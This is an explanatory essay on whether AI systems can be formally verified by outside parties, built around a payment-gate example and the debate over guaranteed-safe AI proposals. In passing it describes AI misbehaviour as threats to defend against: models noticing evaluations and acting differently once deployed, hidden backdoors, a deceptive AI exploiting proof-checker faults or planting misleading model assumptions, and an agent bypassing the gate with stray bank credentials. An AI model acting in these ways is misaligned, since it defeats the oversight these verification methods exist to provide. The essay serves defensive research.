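# External formal verification of AI systems: whether it is feasible and what assurance it gives

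## What external formal verification means and what it asks us to trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Computer scientists developed it to rule out faults in chips, operating systems and other products where a failure could do serious damage. External formal verification of an AI system means that a party other than the developer checks such a proof without relying on the AI's own judgement. Supporters hope it could give governments, customers and the public stronger reasons for confidence than a developer's word or test results. How realistic that hope is depends on which properties anyone can prove about an AI system today, and on how much people must still take on trust even after a proof passes its check.

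### The parts of a proof

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) to pay its invoices, and wants it never to send more than $10,000 in a day. The language model reads the invoices and proposes payments. A short conventional program, the gate, sits between the model and the bank and keeps a running total of the day's payments. If a proposed payment would bring the total to $10,000 or less, the gate forwards it and records the new total. Otherwise, the gate blocks the payment and leaves the total unchanged. The total resets to zero at midnight.

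A formal proof about this arrangement has four parts. The specification is the exact statement, in a formal language, of the property to prove. In this case, the property is that the payments the gate forwards on any one day total no more than $10,000. The model is a mathematical description of the gate and whatever it interacts with, here the bank and the clock. (This is separate from the language model.) The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. The day's total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a proposal arrives, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the gate either leaves the total alone or changes it to a figure that it has just checked is no more than $10,000. So the total never passes the limit, however many proposals arrive and whatever they contain. The checker is a program that reads the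 proof and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of logic. In Lean and Rocq, two widely used programs for writing proofs, the checker is a small core called the kernel.

The division is old. *A Tool for the Certification of PLCs based on a Coq Semantics* (2011), which deals with the computers that run factory machinery, combines a system description, a property and a proof in a single certificate, which the core of Coq (Rocq's former name) then checks. Proposals for proving AI systems safe often list a world model, a specification and a verifier instead, and count the proof and its checker as part of the verifier.

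A test covers only the inputs that were tried. Payments between one cent and $10,000 come in a million different amounts, so there are a million million million possible sequences of three payments. A machine that tried a million sequences every second would need more than 31,000 years to test them all, and a busy day, with more than three payments, has even more possible sequences. The proof covers all of them in a few sentences because it doesn't consider them one at a time. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety guarantees by how much they cover. The weakest cover a finite set of tested inputs, stronger ones cover an assumed distribution of inputs, and the strongest cover every action that the AI could emit.

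Another reason to want more than tests is that an AI may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive, and can tell when it is being evaluated, may look harmless during the evaluation and act differently once in use.

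The 96% figure counts how often the model raised the possibility, and does not show that it behaved any better as a result. But the figure weakens the assumption that makes tests informative, that behaviour under test is a fair sample of behaviour in use. Monitoring agents while they work is the usual second line of defence, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening too, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. The proof about the gate avoids the problem because it covers every proposal the language model could make, whether or not the model has noticed a test.

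### Outside the AI and outside the developer

"External" has two meanings here, and in practice a check often meets only one of them. It can mean that the check happens outside the AI, so that a separate program decides whether a proof holds. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on this meaning in *Provably Safe Systems*, where they argue that a checker can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. "External" can also mean that someone outside the company, such as a regulator, customer or auditor, runs the check. A check is external only in the first sense if a company runs a proof checker on code from its own AI, and only in the second if an auditor asks the company's chatbot to grade its own safety. External formal verification, as defined above, requires both.

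A scheme from the 1990s meets both conditions. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system could safely run a program from a stranger. The operating system defines and publishes a safety policy. The stranger supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. Each program's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. They reported that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

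Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the search involves choosing at each point among many possible next steps, most of which lead nowhere, whereas a checker only has to read the finished proof through once. Similarly, filling in a sudoku may take an hour, but confirming that a full grid is correct takes a minute.

Because the checker examines every step, nobody needs to trust the finder. As *A Tool for the Certification of PLCs* explains, a bad proof may cause the checker to reject a true property, but it can never cause it to accept a false one. (A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it can certify every true claim of a given kind, so this tool is sound but not necessarily complete.) Necula observed in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that most attempts to alter the program or its proof make the check fail, and that in the few cases where an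 altered pair still passes, the altered program is also safe. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), which settled a mathematical question about sorting circuits by a large computer search, lists which of its components need to be trusted. The search algorithm does not, but the proof-checking core of Isabelle, another proof assistant, does.

The same reasoning lets people use proofs from an AI they do not trust. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted checker paired with a search that a human, an automated routine or an AI may carry out. The AI does the laborious part, and the result does not depend on its honesty. An outside inspector with modest resources could likewise check in minutes a proof that took a developer months to produce, as long as the developer hands it over and lets the inspector see the system it describes.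 Companies may well resist showing the system, for commercial and security reasons.

### What there is to verify

"Verified AI" can refer to any of four different objects, and success in verifying one carries over poorly to the others.

The most ambitious target is the behaviour of the neural network itself. For the payment agent, this would mean proving that no invoice, however worded, can make the language model propose a payment above $10,000. *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) describes the general aim as proving that a trained model satisfies desired safety properties.

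A more modest target is the software and hardware around the network, such as the gate. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a minimal piece of software for building AI agents. Their proof replaces the AI with an empty procedure that may return any action from a fixed set of types. They prove that the surrounding software lets through only what the policy permits, whatever the procedure returns. The proof therefore doesn't require us to trust the AI, its instructions or its training. However, the property has to concern effects at the boundary between the agent and the world, and Moon and Varshney state that truthfulness and non-deception are outside their scope. The gate has the same limitation. If the language model accepts a forged invoice for $9,000, the gate forwards the payment and the proof still holds.

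Verification can also target what the AI produces, whether that is a piece of code or a single proposed action. A talk by the developers of Lean (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that, working on its own, converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. It then proved that, for any data up to a stated size and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but a proof guarantees only what its specification literally states. This theorem doesn't require the files to get smaller, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

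Finally, some claims concern how a developer trained an AI or is running it now. A company might claim that the language model answering customers today is the one an auditor examined last month, or that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power. Cryptographic methods can prove some of these claims without revealing the company's secrets. However, a proof that the right language model is running does not show whether it behaves well.

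### What remains to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean, including the specification, the model, the checker and the hardware. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) acknowledges that no proof about a real-world artefact is complete and self-contained, and calls the trusted base the main threat to the validity of a verification result. The paper's proof concerns drivers, the software that operates hardware devices, and it relies among other things on the device not malfunctioning. Researchers have found faults in the trusted bases of verified systems.

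*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports the computer scientist Robert Pollack's distinction between whether a proof is valid within a given formal system and whether the theorem means what people think it means. A small checker can answer the first question, but no checker can settle the second, because it is informal. Lean's reference manual likewise says that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of security tools for cryptographic proofs, therefore counts the theorem statement as part of the trusted base. A checker will accept a proof of an empty or misstated theorem, even though the proof does not establish the intended claim.

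Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will not cause a given harm, can then take the form of a bound. Suppose that the specification rules out the harm, that the model is right wherever it matters, that the checker accepted only a valid proof, and that the system in use is the one that the proof describes. Then the harm cannot happen. So if it does happen, at least one of those four conditions has failed, and the chance of the harm is at most the sum of the chances of the four failures:

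P(harm) ≤ P(specification permits it) + P(model is wrong where it matters) + P(checker accepted a false proof) + P(deployed system is not the one verified)

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are related. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What may have gone wrong | How it could happen to the payment agent | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
| The specification permits the harm | The limit applies to calendar days, so $20,000 can leave within two minutes around midnight | 5% |
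| The model is wrong where it matters | The bank retries a payment after a lost connection and pays it twice | 3% |
| The checker accepted a false proof | A fault in the kernel lets an invalid step through | 0.01% |
| The deployed system is not the one verified | The company runs two copies of the gate to handle more traffic, and each keeps its own total | 1% |
| Upper bound on the chance of harm | | 9.01% |

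With these numbers, a checker one hundred times more reliable would lower the bound from 9.01% to 9.0001%, and a perfect checker would lower it to 9%. Halving the chance of a bad specification would lower it to 6.51%. Effort spent on the specification therefore lowers the bound far more here than effort spent on the checker, but machines help least with the specification because somebody has to decide what the company wanted.

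The bound is an upper limit, and the true chance of harm may be well below it. A loophole at midnight does no harm if no one ever uses it, and many loopholes in ordinary software go unused for years. But an AI agent under pressure to clear a backlog of invoices might find the midnight loophole quickly, as might a criminal who studied the gate. The more capable the parties searching for loopholes are, the less we can rely on the true chance of harm being well below the bound.

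The same consideration applies to the checker, even though its 0.01% looks negligible. Every large program has faults, and *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem* does not expect its trusted base to be free of them. A fault in a kernel does damage only if a proof triggers it, which is unlikely when the proof's author is honest, but a deceptive AI could look for the fault on purpose. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool that compares the theorem against a trusted copy and runs several independently written kernels. An attacker would then need a fault that affects every kernel at once. According to the manual, this check still assumes, among other things, that the isolated environment in which the tool builds the proof is secure and that the trusted copy of the theorem contains no human error.

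Evidence about the last failure in the table tends to come from testing. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proves properties of a system for governing what AI programs may do, but acknowledges that its guarantees do not transfer if the running software departs from the formal model. To look for departures, the project ran key parts of the software and a formal description of them on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of instructions and found no disagreement. By ordinary statistics, this makes it unlikely that the two disagree on more than about one in 23,000 sequences drawn in the same way. The result is good evidence about typical use but much weaker evidence about a sequence designed to cause trouble, so the link between the proof and the running system is still subject to the limits of testing.

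Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on a comparable link, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface they verified. If the payment agent came across a second set of bank credentials in an old email, it could pay people without going through the gate. Someone has to inspect the company's computers to find out whether such credentials exist.

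The bound also shows how much an outside party contributes. Suppose a developer writes the specification, builds the model, finds the proof and deploys the system, then invites an auditor to rerun the checker. Rerunning it affects only 0.01 of the 9.01 percentage points. To affect the rest, the auditor would have to judge whether the specification captures the harm, compare the model with the world it describes, and confirm which software is running. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the side that receives the program sets the safety policy, so the outsider controls the specification from the start. An AI developer that publishes its own theorem and proof gives the outsider considerably less control.

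## Proposals for proving AI systems safe, and the case against them

The payment gate is a small program that enforces a simple rule. Some researchers want the same kind of proof for AI systems that balance power grids, drive cars or screen DNA orders, where the harm would happen in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed version of this proposal. It describes a family of methods for giving an AI system a numerical safety guarantee before anyone relies on it.

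### The argument that tests are not enough

AI developers already test their models and employ red teams, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. A red team can prove that a model misbehaves by finding a failure, but it learns much less when it finds none. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also use cryptography to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for harmful behaviour, so that it is extremely hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

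Part of the difficulty is the amount of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, the paper suggests, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the test without one. With 95% confidence, the result supports a limit of about three failures per million miles. More driving would tighten the limit, but it would not help if conditions changed. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they were used to them, and the test miles would then no longer represent the road. Test results can also be unrepresentative when conditions stay the same, if an AI can tell a test from real use and behaves differently.

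Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state their assumptions about the world and reason from them, as engineers do. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, because bridge builders reduced failures with calculations, safety margins and inspections.

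### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world.

The payment agent shows why the world model matters. One can prove that the gate forwards no more than $10,000 a day while knowing almost nothing about the bank, because the claim covers only the gate's own output. But most of the harms that people fear from AI are outcomes, such as the account losing more than $10,000 in a day. To prove that this can't happen, one also has to assume something about the bank, for instance that it never pays twice.

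The authors grade possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, compared with models that scientists have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
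| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models formally verified against the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, every part audited by humans | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
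| 6 | | Handwritten rules for broad properties that take great effort to formalise | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in every context | Such sampling combined with a guided search |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
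| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Each column is a separate scale. The payment gate has a Level 3 specification and a Level 10 verifier, because its proof fits in a few sentences. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at Level 8 or above where people need strong guarantees.

Some of the higher levels may not be achievable. The authors name the immense amount of computation required as a main obstacle to a Level 4 world model. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead that the model should allow for a set of possible human actions, and that the proof should hold for all of them. One system could combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

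The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives a general form that amounts to this:

For every starting condition C in a stated set, P(the system behaves unsafely, given C) ≤ p

In one of Dalrymple's examples, p is one in 10,000, and the specification counts someone as harmed only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Harm from a storm therefore doesn't count against the AI. But the comparison also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. If doing nothing would cause a blackout on a power grid, a controller that caused the same blackout would count as harming nobody.

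Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how a guarantee weakens when the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 1,000 unless someone uses the pauses to correct the model.

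### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a more sweeping proposal the year before. They assume that some powerful AI systems will be hostile, or will work for hostile people, and they want equipment to carry out an AI system's instructions only if a proof comes with them. For the payment agent, the bank's own hardware would reject any payment that arrived without a proof that it obeyed the rules.

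The scheme builds on Necula and Lee's programs that carry their own proofs, and extends the idea to physical devices. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal rule before carrying it out. "Meta-contracts" govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Computer chips would run only programs that came with proofs of compliance, and governments would require this of all suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to make a virus. The AI that designs molecules, the chips in the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety first.

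Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about neural networks, because they consider the inner workings too messy. Instead, an AI would discover a useful method and then write it as conventional code with a proof, or a second AI would extract the method from the first one's network. Humans would write the specifications with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a serious difficulty with the first option. An AI may need to be as capable as a human to turn its own know-how into code, and some researchers say it will be too late by then.

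They call their proposal the only path to guaranteed control, and support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit how long a proof will be or guarantee that anyone can find it. A proof may also be missing because the axioms leave something out. Without an axiom that the bank never pays twice, there is no proof that the account is safe, even if the bank never does pay twice. The argument gives a good reason to design systems whose safety is easy to prove, but it doesn't show that people can design all the systems they need this way.

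### The British programme and its revision

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after it had passed a proof check. AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI models would search for proofs. A special form of training would produce a neural network that was easy to verify. A formally verified checker would then accept or reject the proof about that network.

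Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a sceptical claim. Scaffolding would show that people can formally specify safety in the real world. Machine Learning would show that an AI trained to meet such a specification can outperform systems without guarantees. Applications would show that organisations will use the result. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The larger hope was an international consensus to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with numerical guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified model, countries and companies might accept this if it took less than 15 years and they could meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring them.

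ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation through the Machine Learning area, but stopped the selection in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, and that many of the skills the team was meant to develop would now probably arrive "by default".

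The second *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Ammann, 2026) sets out the new plan. The £18 million moved to the first technical area, now called Tooling. It funds a common mathematical language for models and specifications, databases where many AI agents can store and check proofs at once, and ways for people to write and audit what the agents produce. It also funds work on whose preferences a specification should reflect, and on how one organisation can rely on another's proof. The second area, Applications, begins with cybersecurity and is meant to move on to hardware, energy, medical devices and scientific models. Ammann attributes the change both to the speed of AI progress and to an international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely to come in time. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient.

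ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before anyone had tried it, so the cancellation is not evidence that the work would have failed. But that work was meant to show that verifiable AI can compete with ordinary AI, and the programme will now test that claim less thoroughly. The programme now starts with software security, where critics of the original proposals are most willing to accept that proofs work. Ammann still wants it to extend to physical systems, including some controlled by neural networks, but the thesis leaves open how fast it can expand beyond cybersecurity.

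### Whether a model can match the physical world

Two critics prompted much of the public debate about these proposals. Andrew Dickson wrote an online essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies to both critics, and Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds continued the argument in the comments.

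Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of its landing computer. The check did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

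Ammann agrees that a guarantee concerns a model, but replies that the model can be sound without being exact. A model that only puts the temperature of a machine somewhere below 50 degrees is very imprecise, yet any proof that relies on it is valid as long as the temperature does stay below 50. Omohundro adds that engineers can choose what they build. Chip designers follow rules that keep their chips within the range where simple models work, and other engineers could design for verification in the same way. (Omohundro says the same about the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop: builders need to verify only the programs that they chose to write.)

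The dispute then becomes whether a model can be both sound and useful. A model that allows any temperature is sound, but nobody could prove anything worthwhile from it. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". Ammann's example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation, which used three extra springs to model the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most human players. However, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error, so the example shows only that a simple model can support good performance, which falls short of a guarantee.

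Dalrymple and colleagues instead reply that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a hostile AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof must cover everything the AI might do.

Both sides like the idea of a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs, and hands control to a safer backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a monitor would be pointless if one had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, which is what the monitor checks. A stronger objection is that the monitor may react too late. For example, a monitor that compared bank statements with the gate's records would discover a double payment only after the bank had made it.

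### Whether the data will be good enough

Even with perfect laws of physics, one cannot predict anything without data about the present state of the world. Dickson expects such data to be far too poor, noting that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. On this view, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating an entire human body in detail.

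Ammann replies that this would be necessary for an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, but not for a limit on what can happen. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that lets the virus in. The method would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on it is too hard to build with current technology. The method also covers only infection, and a DNA sequence could do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a poison.

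In Omohundro's simpler answer, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more feasible because the proof no longer involves any biology. But if the board lists a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the proof will still hold. Omohundro denies that the 2023 proposal involved automatically judging which sequences are safe. However, that proposal described a design AI that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans", and one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI that verifies the risk of each sequence. The critics were therefore objecting to something supporters had written, though their objection does not apply to Omohundro's narrower version.

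### Whether anyone can specify harm

A commenter on Dickson's post accepted that programmers can specify what a program does, and may soon be able to prove it routinely. But the commenter objected that nobody can specify that a program harms nothing anywhere else. For example, an old database server might have an undiscovered fault that a particular series of ordinary requests would trigger. Proving that a program never sends such a series would require a description of every server it might contact, including the faults nobody has found, and living things would be even harder to describe.

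Ammann replies that a specification can name the states that a particular system must avoid, instead of defining harm in general. For example, an advanced AI might run a chemical plant with a simple, cautious controller as its backup. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the plant to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails, the backup takes over. Someone has to define the safe states, though not good behaviour for the advanced AI. The arrangement protects only against dangers that those states describe, so it would not protect the stranger's database.

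Omohundro's emphasis on infrastructure offers a better answer to the database example. One could prove that the server withstands every sequence of requests, instead of proving that every program is harmless. The specification is much easier to write, because the server's owner knows what it is supposed to do. But this protects only the systems that someone has rebuilt and verified, and an attacker can turn to the rest. People and other living things can't be rebuilt this way.

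More recent work suggests that specifications remain the weak point even in software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal language usually produces well-formed statements, but often with the wrong meaning. Moon and Varshney describe a possible failure of their own process in which the verifier accepts the proof and every automatic check passes, but part of the safety property is empty, so nothing monitors for the harm when the agent runs.

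### Whether the guarantees would be strong enough

Dickson says supporters promise a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world, and considers this far beyond anything engineers have achieved. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes no such promise, because the specification can include an acceptable probability of harm. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, who write about making sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

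A probabilistic claim is more modest, but it still needs a good model, and a small probability can seem more precise than it is.

### Whether the routes to safety lead far enough

Hatfield-Dodds favours formal verification as one method among several, but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless to verify the neural network itself, because even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees about the kind of network behind today's language models. Both would check what the AI proposes to do rather than its inner workings.

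A second route is to use a world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and suggests in the talk that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. This is a real advantage for outsiders such as regulators, who can dispute an assumption if they can read it, though writing it down does not make it any truer.

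Some supporters also propose using AI to produce verified software that people would use instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete at the tasks machine learning does best. The approach is also unstable, because anyone can turn a powerful tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and automatically carrying out the answer. To prevent this, Omohundro proposes controlling the hardware on which powerful AI runs. Omohundro concedes that this would be easier if such AI needed enormous data centres, but even models small enough for a mobile phone may become capable of harm.

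In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objected more generally that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when arguing that guarantees matter. Ammann had partly anticipated this in the reply, writing that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann argued, however, that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing power, water and computer networks would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. A secure power grid would still not prevent an AI from deceiving the grid's operators.

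### Whether AI will help in time

Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but expects it to help much less with building models and writing specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. If that help comes only from a superhuman AI, it will come too late. Ammann replies that AI assistants should be able to draft models for experts much as they already draft code, and cites a formal mathematics benchmark on which the best success rate rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

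Events since then have favoured the supporters' position on proofs. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because AI was improving faster than expected. There is less evidence about AI's help with models and specifications, which also carries a risk. A dishonest AI could put a misleading assumption into the world model, and the proof checker would not catch it. Ammann therefore wants people to be able to audit every model, and the 2026 thesis acknowledges that the benefit from AI depends on how reliable and well-intentioned it is.

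Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer is to link the two with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, so people must trust the hardware.

### What both sides accept, and what could settle the rest

The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both accept that a proof is about a model, and that someone must judge how well the model fits reality. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro expects to verify the inner workings of a large language model, and neither critic disputes the value of verified software. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds both want formal verification to be one approach among several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly lists guaranteed safety as a research area, while describing the necessary world models as challenging to construct.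 The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone can produce true and useful guarantees about complicated physical systems soon enough to matter.

Arguments alone can't settle whether AI systems can be proved safe. An objection can rule out one method while leaving others open. For example, nobody can simulate a human body for years, but it might still be possible to prove that a DNA synthesizer can only make sequences on a given list. A reply can show that a method is possible in principle without showing that it is practical. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that they would already exist if they were practical. Their absence is good evidence that they were impractical in the past, when experts had to write proofs by hand at great expense. That evidence becomes weaker as AI makes proofs cheaper, but only to the extent that the obstacle was writing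 the proofs rather than modeling the world.

A working example would be better evidence, and Hatfield-Dodds has asked for one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no current approach to verifying agents' plans that is sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful all at once. ARIA's programme, which ends in late 2027, is meant to produce demonstrations, beginning with software. For a physical system, the developers would have to publish the guarantee first and then let others watch the system operate. If they guaranteed a failure rate below one in 10,000 runs, a failure in the first hundred would be strong evidence against the guarantee, since it would happen at most 1% of the time if the guarantee were correct. Confirming the guarantee with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the runs.

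## Mathematical limits on what any verifier can prove

Some limits on verification follow from mathematical theorems, so better tools and more capable AI will not remove them. Most of these theorems concern methods that must work for every program, every network or every true statement. A developer usually wants a proof about one particular system, which these theorems often do not rule out.

### Why no method works for every program

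In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a program, D, existed. Someone could then write another program, G, that reads a program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If D predicts that it stops, G runs for ever. Otherwise, G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts. This makes D wrong about G, so no such program can exist.

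*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the halting problem to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. A program could search for a solution to a puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a gatekeeper that always recognised safe programs could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. In one example, the program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. In a test of a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the forbidden action, but this doesn't show what it will do later.

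Rice's theorem extends the result to behaviour in general. Take any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that does nothing lacks the property, and that some other program has it. Make the second program wait until an arbitrary computation has finished. The combined program then has the property only if the computation stops, so anyone who could detect the property could solve the halting problem. (If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

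Pérez-Acle asks whether a single method, given unlimited time, could at least confirm every violation of a rule, or every case of compliance.

| Rule | Can one method confirm every violation? | Can one method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| What the program publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |
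| Any of these rules, for a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

A forbidden action is easy to confirm because it is visible once it happens. A leak is harder to confirm. If a program publishes a number when the secret is "yes" and nothing when it is "no", the silent run might still publish the same number later. Pérez-Acle proves that a method can confirm a kind of visible behaviour only if, for each program that shows it, some finite record of events is enough to establish that the program shows it. "The program requests approval before its first payment" meets this condition, but "the program never makes an unapproved payment" does not.

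These results limit completeness but not soundness. A gatekeeper can refuse every program that arrives without a safety proof, as the operating system in Necula and Lee's scheme does. But it will then refuse some safe programs too, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one for any sound gatekeeper. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never accept such a proof, so the search never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the gatekeeper can't approve it. In four worked examples, this program was only about 940 characters longer than the gatekeeper's code.

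Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe. Random programs are a poor guide to what an AI would write, especially a hostile one. But as Omohundro argued, developers need to verify only the programs they choose to write, such as the payment gate.

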